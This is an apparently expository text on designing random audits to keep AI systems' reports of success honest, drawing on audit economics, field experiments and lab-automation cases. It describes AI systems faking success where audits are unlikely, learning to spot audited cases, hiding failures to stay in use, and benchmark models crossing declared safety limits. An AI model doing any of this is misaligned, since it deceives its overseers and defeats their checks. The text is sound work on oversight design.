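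### Paying to verify a report

Economists have studied this problem mainly in borrowers, taxpayers and polluters. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled two parties, one of whom has an income that the other cannot see without an expensive audit. Suppose a firm borrows money for a project and only the firm knows what the project earned. If the lender took a share of the reported profit without auditing, the firm would always report the lowest possible profit, so any payment without an audit has to be a fixed sum. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract with a fixed rule for audits is an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays the fixed sum and the lender audits only when the firm claims to have earned too little to pay it. Similar reasoning explains insurance deductibles, since small losses are not worth the cost of verifying.

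In both cases, the money goes toward checking claims that would benefit whoever makes them. For an AI system that repairs pipes, that is usually the claim that a repair succeeded. An overseer can usually accept a report of failure without checking it, unless reporting failure also brings some advantage, such as passing a difficult job to a human crew.

Firms can be kept honest without auditing every claim of low profit. Townsend used an example with two possible incomes to show that random audits can do better. A firm caught lying would lose everything it had earned, so lying remains unattractive even if the chance of an audit is somewhat below 100%, and each audit avoided saves money. The harsher the penalty, the lower the audit rate can be, though it can never reach zero. Mookherjee and Png (1989) reached a similar conclusion about taxes in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*.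 They found that, in very general circumstances, a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward audited taxpayers found to be truthful.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a false report of success gains *g* if nobody checks it and loses *L* if somebody does, while an honest report of failure earns nothing. If the audit rate is *q*, a false report is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average. Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

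*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *g*, the overseer has to check at least 10% of reports.

This assumes that a check always exposes a false report and leads to the penalty. If it does so only with probability *d*, the required audit rate rises to *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)). When *d* is smaller than *g*/(*g* + *L*), the required rate is above 100%, so the system would still gain on average from false reports even if every report were checked.

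| Loss when caught | Audit rate needed if every check succeeds | Audit rate needed if half of checks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 40% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 2% |

Deterrence depends on the share of results the overseer checks, while the precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number checked. If a system has produced 100,000 results, 299 checks can rule out a 1% failure rate, but they cover only 0.3% of the results. At that audit rate, the system has an incentive to be honest only if the loss from being caught is at least 333 times the gain from cheating. Auditing 10% of the results would take 10,000 checks, which would cost $5 million at $500 each.

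The overseer can also reduce the gain from faking a success. Brzustowski and Erlanson studied how someone should divide a good among people who all want more of it when only some of them can be audited (*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, 2024). The best method they found combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal division. Similarly, an overseer could give an unchecked success only half the usual reward. With the penalty unchanged at nine times the original gain, the required audit rate falls from 10% to about 5%, but unchecked real successes also earn less.

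Mookherjee and Png propose a bonus for honesty, which helps most where penalties are small. If an honest report earns a bonus *b* when checked, the threshold becomes *g*/(*g* + *L* + *b*). When the loss and the bonus both equal the gain, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. The bonus must also cover honest reports of failure, so the overseer has to audit some of those.

### Keeping a promise to inspect

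An overseer who promises a certain audit rate may be tempted to break the promise. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and another party who may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to 1960s work on arms control.

Suppose a check costs $200 and catching a false report is worth $4,000 to the overseer. If fewer than 5% of reports are false, the average check costs more than it gains, so an overseer who decides day by day will stop checking. Lying then becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for 5% of reports to be false and for the overseer to check a share *g*/(*g* + *L*) of all reports, where *g* is what the other party gains from an undetected lie and *L* is what it loses if caught. At that rate of checking, the other party does equally well by lying or being honest.

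An overseer can do better by committing to the audits in advance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector who has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of occasions when the other party could break a rule. If the inspector commits to the random schedule they would have used anyway, the other party obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. For an overseer, committing means setting aside the audit budget beforehand, so that nobody cancels the later audits because the earlier ones were clean.

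A contractor can exploit a fixed inspection quota by counting inspections. If it knows that a utility will inspect ten of 100 repairs, then after the tenth inspection it knows that the remaining repairs won't be inspected. The utility can avoid this by giving each repair an independent 10% chance of inspection, although it then needs some spare money in case more than ten are selected.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a deadline, called the critical time, to the inspection game. The inspector must detect a violation within this time for the agreement to serve its purpose. If a leaking joint can undermine a road in six months, an audit after a year comes too late to prevent the damage, whatever the penalty.

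### What can serve as a penalty for an AI system

During training, the nearest equivalent of a fine is a negative reward. At a 10% audit rate, the audit-corrected reward for a false pass is 1 if nobody checks it and −9 if somebody does. A false pass then earns the same on average as an honest failure, which is the break-even point of the deterrence condition, so the penalty has to be slightly larger to favour honesty. If developers limit penalties to −1 to keep training stable, *L* equals *g* and the required audit rate rises to 50%.

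The threat of a penalty can deter a person even if nobody has yet received one, but reinforcement learning generally changes a system's behavior only when the penalty occurs. If a system reports falsely in one attempt in 1,000 and auditors check 10% of attempts, training includes about one penalty per 10,000 attempts. Once developers deploy a model and stop training it, a penalty has no effect until they train it again.

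Withdrawing a system from use prevents further failures by that system, whether or not it can respond to the threat of withdrawal. The threat would deter false reports only if the system could foresee withdrawal and acted to avoid it. Developers have good reason not to encourage that behavior, because a system that acted to stay in use would also have a motive to hide its failures from every other check.

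The operator's liability fits the economic model best, because companies respond to money. Suppose a contractor uses an AI system to plan and certify repairs, and certifying a bad joint as sound saves $900. At a 10% audit rate, the contractor must stand to lose at least $8,100 when an audit exposes the false certificate, through a fine, a refund or lost business, so that false certificates aren't profitable on average. This works only if the contractor can afford the loss and can improve the system, replace it or add its own inspections. The contractor could also learn to predict the audits.

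### Responding to audits without intending to

An AI system can behave better under audit for two reasons. It may deliberately use information about the audit to work out when a false report would succeed. Alternatively, training may have linked sound work to some feature of the audited cases, without the system representing an audit.

Suppose half of a system's repairs take place by day and half at night. Auditors check 10% of the daytime repairs and none of the nighttime ones, so the overall audit rate is 5%. If the developers use that overall rate in the audit-corrected reward, a false pass receives a reward of −19 when an audit exposes it and 1 otherwise. The average reward for a false pass is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19), or −1, by day and 1 at night. The average across day and night is zero, as it should be, but training still rewards every false pass at night. If the system can tell day from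 night, it may learn to repair pipes properly by day and only satisfy the proxy at night.

The overseer can test for a deliberate response by telling the system that audits have stopped while continuing them in secret. If the work gets worse at once, without further training, the system is probably using that information, since a habit triggered by darkness should not change. If the work stays the same, the evidence against a deliberate response is weaker, because the system may have disregarded the announcement or had other reasons to expect a check. Secret audits of night repairs are the more urgent test, and would reveal the difference in quality whether it comes from habit or a deliberate response.

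The remedies also differ. If the audits used for training include night repairs, darkness no longer indicates that a repair will go unaudited. A system that deliberately predicts audits could use another clue instead, so the overseer also has to select repairs for audit unpredictably.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a firm no longer controls its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

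The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat $900 per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

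Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement was not simply due to using better firms, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one.

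About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% above it.

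The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot isolate how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might weaken over time if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

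### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the audit rate across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with public money. A typical village received around $8,800 and faced a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told villages in randomly selected subdistricts that they were certain to be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

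To measure theft, engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square samples from each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the village had used. Surveyors collected local prices and wages. Missing spending was the difference between what the village said it had spent and the road's estimated cost. Since some material disappears even when nobody steals, the researchers built four short test roads to estimate normal losses.

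Missing spending was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit rate and 19.2% in villages that knew they would be audited. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and the parts of the project included. The engineers took their samples before the final audits, and villages also audited during construction showed no significant further improvement. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

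Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when the audit rate was 100%. The auditors found a problem in 90% of villages, but most findings concerned procedures, such as missing receipts, and could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and in the deterrence condition, *q* was 1 but *d*, the chance that an audit led to a serious penalty, was much lower. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that guaranteed audits would reduce missing spending to about 6%, which suggests that the consequences of exposure matter as much as the audit rate.

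Officials also seem to have shifted to a benefit that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to be paid to work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of favouritism, though officials may have trusted their relatives to work well.

Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. An intermediate audit rate might be better value, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits while the benefits may level off. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it cannot show the rate at which honesty becomes more profitable than theft.

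### From people to AI systems

Both experiments apply most directly to the companies that build and operate AI systems. A company that hires its own inspector to certify its AI system's repairs is in much the same position as a polluting plant in Gujarat under the old rules.

AI systems may respond to audits differently from people. Indonesian officials spent more honestly after learning that their road would be audited, before any auditor had inspected it. A language model might respond to an audit announcement in its instructions, but a robot controller that takes in only camera images cannot receive one. Neither system faces a clear equivalent of public embarrassment or a lost election.

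The shift towards hiring relatives probably has an equivalent in AI, because training can produce a similar shift even if the system has no motive. If auditors test whether a repaired joint leaks but ignore how well the crew packed the soil around it, training may favour quick repairs that don't leak but let the road sink. The overseer should therefore vary some of what the audits measure.

Unlike a group of contractors, copies of an AI system also share the same model. If one copy fails because of a fault in the model, the overseer has reason to look for that fault at every site, and retraining can correct all the copies. But a clue that reveals which cases are audited can affect behavior at every site at once.

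### Rules for designing an audit

The overseer should choose cases at random and without notice, where possible after the work is finished. A utility, for example, can select joints after crews have filled the trenches, when it is too late to take more care over the chosen ones. The overseer should publish the overall audit rate, for deterrence, but keep the selection secret. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of the ordinary audits in advance and could have run their pollution controls more carefully on those days, but they did not know when the repeat visits would come.

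*Audited cases should look like the rest.* Vehicle emissions tests show why. Regulators used to test new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a known pattern of speeds. Many diesel cars met the limits there but emitted far more on the road. Some contained software that detected the test and switched to a cleaner setting. Manufacturers had tuned others to perform well under test conditions that did not represent ordinary driving. Measurements with portable instruments on real roads exposed both problems.

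An overseer can train a separate model to predict which cases auditors will check, using only information available to the AI system. If the predictions are better than chance, the audited cases contain a clue that the system could use to recognize them. Laboratories can remove one obvious clue by hiding which protein designs came from an AI system.

Auditing risky cases more often gives the system a clue about which cases will be checked. If auditors check 20% of deliveries to flats but only 1% of deliveries to houses, the system has an incentive to be honest about houses only if the loss from being caught is at least 99 times the gain from cheating undetected. The overseer should first audit every case at the minimum rate needed to deter cheating, then add extra audits where the risk is higher.

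*The party under audit should not choose or pay its auditors.* An independent body should assign them and pay a flat fee that covers the full measurement. A market price below that cost, as in Gujarat, suggests that some auditors are not measuring. Control over even a small part of the process can affect the outcome. Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms about the road projects. Missing spending fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the forms, although some versions of the analysis could not rule out chance. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them, and the comments that came back were more favourable.

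*Repeated measurements.* The deterrence condition applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor can save $500 by inventing a reading, and an independent team repeats 20% of readings. The auditor must then stand to lose at least $2,000 when the team finds the invention. Honest readings can differ, especially if conditions change between visits, so Duflo and colleagues based the accuracy bonus on average differences across several pollutants. If a test destroys the sample, the first team has to keep some material for the second.

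Audits should use instruments that the system cannot influence. Denying it access to the meter's software may not be enough. A system that controls a water network could make a leak look smaller by lowering the pressure, since less water then escapes through the same hole. The utility's staff would have to choose when to measure, record the pressure with separate equipment, and compare leaks at the same pressure.

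## Worked case: AI-designed experiments in laboratories

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which its Claude models designed 1,440 proteins and two outside laboratories made and measured them. The company released both the models' rankings and the laboratories' results, so anyone can check how well the rankings, which are a proxy, match the measured outcomes. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how the campaign worked.

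Each design was meant to be a *binder*, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target protein. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 targets and a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a binder-design campaign. They chose where on each target the designs should bind, installed open-source design software and generated candidates. They ranked the candidates with *co-folding* models, which predict the joint shape of a design and its target and give a confidence score. That score was a proxy for the outcome, measured binding. After one or two days, each campaign returned a ranked list of 30 designs per target. Anthropic placed the order for the designs without changing any design or its rank.

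The orders listed the shuffled sequences without the model, campaign or rank behind each one. Adaptyv Bio made the proteins without living cells, and Twist Bioscience made them in human cells. Both tested binding mainly with surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules sticking to a surface. Of the 1,320 designs with usable readings, 354 (26.8%) bound their targets. The rate ranged from 72 of 90 designs on one target to none of 90 on another.

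### What the verdicts cost

Claude produced the designs in a day or two, but measuring them took weeks. According to Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered*, the company returned data on 1,260 designs in under 21 days. Adaptyv Bio calls the campaign an "open-loop experiment" because Claude never saw the measurements and so could not use them to redesign.

Testing all 1,440 designs in one laboratory would cost between $171,000 and $310,000 at Naughton's prices of $119 to $215 per design. Anthropic allowed $50,000 of computing for each campaign that covered 14 targets at once and $10,000 for each that covered a single target. These budgets total $290,000, or about $200 per delivered design, excluding the cost of running Claude. Computing therefore cost about as much as testing, even though generating one design costs only cents, because most of the money went on producing and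 scoring the many candidates that Claude did not deliver.

Adaptyv Bio estimates that a curious amateur could now run a campaign, including the laboratory work, for a couple of thousand dollars. At Naughton's prices, $2,000 buys at most 16 assays and leaves nothing for computing. Anyone working at that scale relies heavily on the proxy to choose which few candidates to test.

### How well the folding scores chose

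Shanehsazzadeh evaluated the folding scores by *average precision*, which is the average, taken at each binder in the ranked list, of the share of designs up to that point that bound. If the binders in a list of five are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Across the 13 targets with enough binders and non-binders to judge, the folding scores averaged 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order, and beat chance on 12. Claude's own ranking, which mostly followed the scores, did about as well but no better.

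The table shows what this was worth to an assay buyer. It pools 41 lists of 30 designs and assumes each assay costs $200.

| Designs tested from each list | Total cost | Share that bound | Cost per binder found | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | $8,200 | 49% | $410 | 12 |
| Top 5 | $41,000 | 44% | $455 | 13 |
| Top 10 | $82,000 | 39% | $513 | 13 |
| All 30 | $246,000 | 28% | $703 | 14 |

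A buyer who needs one working binder per target should start at the top of the list. The 49% figure comes from only 41 designs, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and probably more because most targets appear in three lists. It would also badly overstate the quality of the whole batch. Anthropic could judge the ranking only because it had paid to test the low-ranked designs as well. Those ranked 11th to 30th still bound about 23% of the time.

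The campaign provides almost no evidence about the designs that Claude rejected. The closest thing to a test involved TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. Anthropic ordered 30 extra designs from one campaign's pool, chosen by a fixed rule based on the folding scores. Two of them bound, as did two of the 30 that Claude had selected. The sample is too small to show that Claude's judgement added nothing, but there is no sign that it beat the rule.

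Before the campaign, the same combination of scores had reached an average precision of 0.66 on a public collection of 3,532 designs, about 11% of which bind. That is six times the overall rate of binding, compared with 1.7 times in the campaign. Some of the drop comes from the different targets and the campaign's higher success rate, which leaves less room for improvement. Selection also contributed, because Claude had already discarded the designs with low scores, and those that remained had similar scores and were harder to tell apart. Seven other folding models not used in the ranking reached an average precision of 0.57 on these remaining designs. Their advantage over the ranking scores is small, but it supports keeping some scoring models out of the selection so that they can be used to check its results.

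### The target where nothing bound

All 90 designs for maltose-binding protein (MBP), a bacterial protein with few features to grip, failed to bind. The scores barely predicted this failure. The three least successful targets, for which 0 of 90, 3 of 90 and 1 of 30 designs bound, had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, a growth factor, was only slightly higher at 0.72, yet 54 of its 90 designs bound. An overseer who relied on the scores would have expected the MBP designs to bind nearly as often.

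An overseer can limit the cost of such a surprise by testing in stages. At $200 per assay, testing the top five designs for a target costs $1,000 and testing the other 25 costs $5,000. If 44% of top-five designs bind on a typical target, all five would fail only about 6% of the time, so five failures are a good reason to pause. But two stages take twice as long. Stopping after the first five would also have missed all three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein, because Claude had ranked them 20th, 21st and 27th.

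Another plausible proxy failed altogether. Drug developers usually test in animals before people, so they want a binder that also sticks to the mouse version of its target. Counting how many of the amino acids the design touches differ between the human and mouse proteins did not predict this. Of the binders with no differences in the contact area, 36% bound the mouse protein, against 52% of those with five or more. The target mattered far more. On TREM2, an immune receptor, 68 of 69 binders also bound the mouse version, while on PD-L1, the target of several cancer drugs, only 2 of 36 did, even though the human and mouse versions of TREM2 are as similar to each other as those of PD-L1.

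### Checking the assay

The two laboratories reached the same verdict on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 89%. Much of this agreement could be luck, because most designs fail and two unrelated tests would often agree. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which means that the laboratories achieved 71% of the possible agreement beyond chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 62% of designs.

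Anthropic settled the 136 disagreements with a rule that matched Adaptyv Bio's result on 118 of them, so the final count of 354 binders is close to the 336 that Adaptyv Bio reported by itself. The analysis labelled each laboratory's data without reference to the other's, and Anthropic published everything needed to recompute the labels. But it wrote the rule for combining them after both laboratories had reported. Setting such a rule beforehand is safer, especially when the company that built the system also decides which of its results count.

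Some disagreements came from how the laboratories made the proteins. At Adaptyv Bio, 61 designs produced no protein, and the laboratory counted them as failures. Five of those designs did bind when Twist made them in human cells. Adaptyv's results alone would not have shown that these five failures were false.

Controls also caught errors in the other direction, where a design would have passed wrongly. One design meant to bind a Nipah virus protein produced a response at Twist that passed the laboratory's quality check. Twist also ran a *negative control*, a test that should find nothing, by flowing an unrelated human protein over the same surface. The same abrupt response appeared, which showed that the instrument had detected a change in the liquid rather than binding.

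A *positive control* is a test that should succeed, and without one, failures are hard to interpret. Adaptyv Bio's plates for MBP included a protein known to bind MBP, and it bound, so the assay was working and the 90 failures were real. By the rule of three, they suggest a success rate below about 3.3% for Claude's MBP designs. The plate for latent GDF-8, an inactive form of a protein that limits muscle growth, had no controls. Fourteen of its 60 designs bound, but its failures are less certain.

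A second laboratory did not help with mature GDF-8, the active form, because the problem was with the target itself. It was the only target Anthropic excluded. Counting the 120 designs for it as failures would have lowered the overall success rate from 26.8% to 24.6% and treated a missing reading as evidence against the designs.

Measurements of the same design can also vary between occasions. Adaptyv Bio had earlier run a public competition to design binders for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. The winning entry had a binding strength of 26 nanomolar, where a lower number means tighter binding. When Adaptyv Bio measured a fresh copy alongside Claude's designs, it measured 45. Mythos Preview's best design measured 3.9 on that plate, a clear improvement. Opus 4.8's best measured 30, better than 45 but worse than 26, and Shanehsazzadeh treats the difference as within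 the normal variation between plates. An old result is therefore a poor baseline for a new system, and the laboratory should remeasure the old design on the same day as the new ones.

Many of the 1,320 designs were also variants of the same basic structure, so they were not fully independent. If only the highest-ranked variant of each structure counts, 200 of 809 bound (24.7%), so the overall conclusion holds. The overlap matters more for individual targets such as TNFα, where Opus 4.8's 12 successes came from four structures, and eight of the 12 came from one. Anthropic also ran nearly every campaign only once, so it cannot tell whether Opus 4.8 is better than Mythos Preview on that target or was luckier.

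### A stricter pass mark

In October 2026, Anthropic described a second campaign, against the nerve poisons in scorpion venom. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups written with Citrini Research, an investment research firm. The same two laboratories tested 211 designs. InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок. ШІ Claude за три дні розробив сотні тисяч білків* (2026) reports that the model had generated 318,484 candidates in 64 hours, so only about one in 1,500 was tested.

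Seventeen designs, or 8% of those tested, passed. The test was stricter than the one in August, so this rate does not show that the newer model did worse than its predecessors. In August, a design could count as a binder on evidence from one laboratory, even if it bound weakly. In October, a design had to bind consistently in both laboratories, reach a set strength and show no noticeable binding to an unrelated human protein. An AI system's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory defined success.

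The 8% average also combines tasks with very different pass rates. InternetUA reports that 11 of 60 designs aimed at a single toxin passed, while none of those meant to bind several toxins did. Someone who wanted a broad antivenom would have learned from the assays that the method had not yet worked for that purpose.

*Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), the firm's account of the project, gives a budget of $200,000 for computing, AI use and laboratory work together. If the project used the whole budget, each tested design cost about $950 and each of the 17 that passed cost about $11,800. *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of the 17 has been shown to neutralise venom. They may not be useful, because a protein can attach to a toxin without stopping it from working.

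A protein designer can thus treat binding as the outcome, but it is only a proxy for what a doctor needs. Adaptyv Bio lists later stages that include checking that the protein is stable and can be manufactured, that it has the intended effect in living cells, and that it is safe and effective in the body. Each stage is harder than the one before. An overseer has to decide which stage counts as the outcome, and rewarding a system for binding will not by itself teach it to make medicines.

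### When software reads the instrument

Measurements have to be interpreted, and errors in interpretation can undermine an otherwise sound experiment. The best-known dispute over such errors concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley led by the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder. In 2023, Ceder's team reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted over 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns.

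A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was not yet reliable and had overlooked *disorder*, in which atoms of two elements share the same positions in a crystal. An ordered crystal that a computer predicts to be new can produce a pattern very similar to that of a known disordered material. They estimated that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

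In January 2026, an author correction revised the A-Lab paper's claims about novelty and about which syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, now cites A-Lab as evidence that such a system can be integrated, rather than for its count of new materials. The robots made powders and the instruments measured them, but the inference from a diffraction pattern to "a new compound", the outcome that mattered, was weak. If the laboratory had used its own software's interpretations of these patterns as rewards, it would have trained an AI system to repeat the software's errors. Periodic Labs' plan to use experimental results as rewards for AI carries the same risk.

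Better software could still make physical results much faster to check. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a chemical sample. The instruments needed only a few minutes per run, but the laboratory's finished report came four days after the first measurement. Claude returned its analysis in under 25 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It first wrongly concluded that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its own work and found that only two had.

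This was a single sample with a known answer, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors would go undetected. An overseer can find out by having an expert reread a random selection of the raw data without seeing the software's conclusions. This costs far less than a new experiment because the samples have already been made and measured. The laboratory does need to keep the raw data, but storing it is inexpensive.

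### Good results from bad runs

A result can be measured correctly without showing how it was reached. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) is a benchmark in which AI models choose experiments, automated laboratories run them, and the models use the readings to choose the next step. The company 律动造物 started the project, and universities including Berkeley and the National University of Singapore helped lead it. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports the first results, from 4,079 physical runs at two sites.

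The runs took 46,626 minutes in total, or about 11 minutes each. That is very fast for a physical check, because the tasks were ones such as matching a colour, adjusting a formulation that responds to acidity, or working out how strong an acid is from the light it absorbs. Even at this pace, 100,000 runs would take more than two years of laboratory time.

AISLE scores models on how efficiently they search, whether they respect safety limits, how well they adapt to equipment changes, and how well they interpret spectra and images. Among the models that completed every part, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 41.19 out of 100, which is a composite and not a success rate. No model led in all four areas, so a model that was good at finding experiments did not necessarily respect safety limits.

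In the tasks with safety limits, no model, including GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement. In one task, the models had to reach a target colour while avoiding colour ranges that the researchers had declared unsafe. The models received the limits in advance, but nearly all entered the unsafe ranges on the way to the target. A reward based only on the final colour would have given those runs a full score. If the unsafe ranges had represented mixtures that overheat, the final sample might still have shown no sign of overheating.

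The forbidden ranges were artificial, so crossing them caused no harm, and a model might avoid a real hazard more reliably. A pass rate of zero also does not distinguish a model that broke the limits once from one that ignored them throughout. But the result shows that telling a model about a limit is not enough to enforce it. An overseer needs a record of the whole run, or equipment that blocks forbidden steps.

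The second problem was drift. A pipetting machine may gradually deliver less liquid than the model specifies. The models in AISLE adjusted later steps in response to the readings, but they showed little ability to recognise that the equipment was at fault and request calibration. Suppose a machine delivers 5% too little and the model learns to specify about 5% more. The experiment succeeds and passes an outcome check, but the machine is still inaccurate, and the next user, who does not know about the adjustment, will get a bad result. The record of the experiment is also wrong, because another laboratory that follows it with an accurate machine will add too much liquid.

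A laboratory can detect drift by regularly repeating a test on a sample with a known answer. To check a pipetting machine, for example, the laboratory can have it dispense a set volume of water onto a balance. If the result changes, the equipment or the measurement is at fault. Without such checks, an AI system that compensates well for drift may hide a failing machine for longer than one that compensates badly.

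These findings are more pressing because the AISLE team hopes to turn the benchmark into a training environment. Each site has a *digital twin*, a simulation of its equipment, where a model can try out plans before using real materials. Real readings are then used to correct the simulation. 机器之心 describes a related system from Google Research, VERID, announced in October 2026. It tracks the robot arm, reagent volumes and supplies in a digital twin, so that an AI agent can rehearse its actions and pass safety checks before carrying them out. Rehearsal can stop a step that the simulation flags as dangerous, but it can't catch a drifting pipette until somebody measures the drift and updates the twin.

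### Recording a claim before the reading

An overseer can also catch faults during a run by checking each step with instruments the laboratory already has. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this with a robot arm controlled by Claude Opus 5.5. The model wrote programs for pouring liquids, heating a beaker, dividing water between dishes and measuring electrical conductivity. It saved the programs that worked, along with notes, for later sessions.

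After each experimental step, the model had to record a claim about what had happened and mark the step as passed, failed or uncertain before it could read the balance, display, camera or other instrument assigned to that step. It then recorded the reading and a verdict beside the original claim. A human operator later judged whether each success criterion had been met, using the instrument records and the model's checks. The model had the criteria in advance but could not change them, the instruments or the operator's judgments.

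The order matters because a claim made after the reading can simply repeat it. If the model makes its claims first, the wrong ones show the overseer where its account of its work is unreliable. If a model claims success on 100 pours and the balance readings contradict ten of those claims, its unsupported reports of success on similar pours deserve little trust. The overseer learns this from readings that the experiment needed anyway.

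Step checks helped the model correct a fault that a final result would not have explained. When dividing water between two dishes, it missed at least one target weight in each of its first three runs. During the third, the balance showed that about 0.8 grams of water arrived after the arm stopped pouring. The model saved a rule to stop pouring 0.8 grams early, and in the next two runs it filled both dishes correctly. In another task, the model treated a lid as already held. The camera showed the lid lying on the bench, so the model picked it up again.

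The last task combined the earlier ones to make a gel that conducts electricity. The procedure took 3 hours and 39 minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the operator, and reading the instruments took less than six and a half minutes of that. Checking individual steps can therefore take very little time compared with running the experiment. The model met all eight criteria, but its two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, a difference of nearly 60% between portions of the same mixture. A gel made by hand measured 0.71. The criteria required a conductivity reading for each gel but did not require the readings to agree, so the perfect score did not establish whether the procedure gives consistent results. Testing that would require more gels.

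Some of the checks were also proxies. The heating criterion used the temperature on the hot plate's display, not the gel's temperature. For the two-hour heating period, the model wrote a program to read the display from 7,388 camera frames. It chose and labelled the program's reference images itself, and looked at the 216 frames the program flagged. An error in those labels could have affected both the program and the model's judgement of whether the step had passed. An independent thermometer in the gel would have been a better check.

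The arm's safety system depended on the model in a similar way. A separate program blocked any movement that was too fast or went beyond the arm's limits, which is the kind of enforcement that AISLE's models lacked. The program also kept the arm out of areas occupied by obstacles, but it relied on the model's list of where the obstacles were, so it would not protect a beaker that the model left off the list.

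Xu and colleagues ran each version of the experiment once, on one bench with one operator. The model and robot took 22% to 59% less time on the last run of each repeated task than on the first, and the model took longer when it started without its saved programs. These comparisons test the value of the saved programs. The researchers did not run the same tasks without the rule about claims, so the evidence for its benefit is the reasoning behind it and a few examples. A laboratory could test the rule with little extra work by having the model record claims in a random half of its runs, then comparing the number of reported faults that the operator confirms in each half.

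## Worked case: warehouses, deliveries and stock

Counting the milk cartons on a shelf costs a few cents, far less than testing a protein, but logistics involves a huge number of results to check. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025), a paper on an Amazon warehouse robot, reports that people put items onto the company's storage shelves more than 14 billion times a year. At five seconds per check, confirming each placement once would take about 19 million hours a year. Companies therefore rely on scans, photographs and database entries, and so does an AI system that orders their stock or plans their deliveries.

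### What the signals can miss

A barcode scan shows that a reader detected a label at a certain time. Suppose a customer buys four flavours of yoghurt and the cashier scans one pot four times. The shop takes the right money, but all four stock records are now wrong. Radio tags let a reader detect many items at once, but the software company Lokad points out that the tags can't show whether a product is damaged, misplaced or inaccessible.

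For deliveries, companies collect *proof of delivery*, usually a scan at the door, a photograph, a signature or some combination of these.

| Signal | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at the door | The label was near the scanner at a recorded time | Wrong item in the box, damage, wrong door |
| Photograph at the door | A parcel was lying at a door | A similar door nearby, damage inside the box, later theft |
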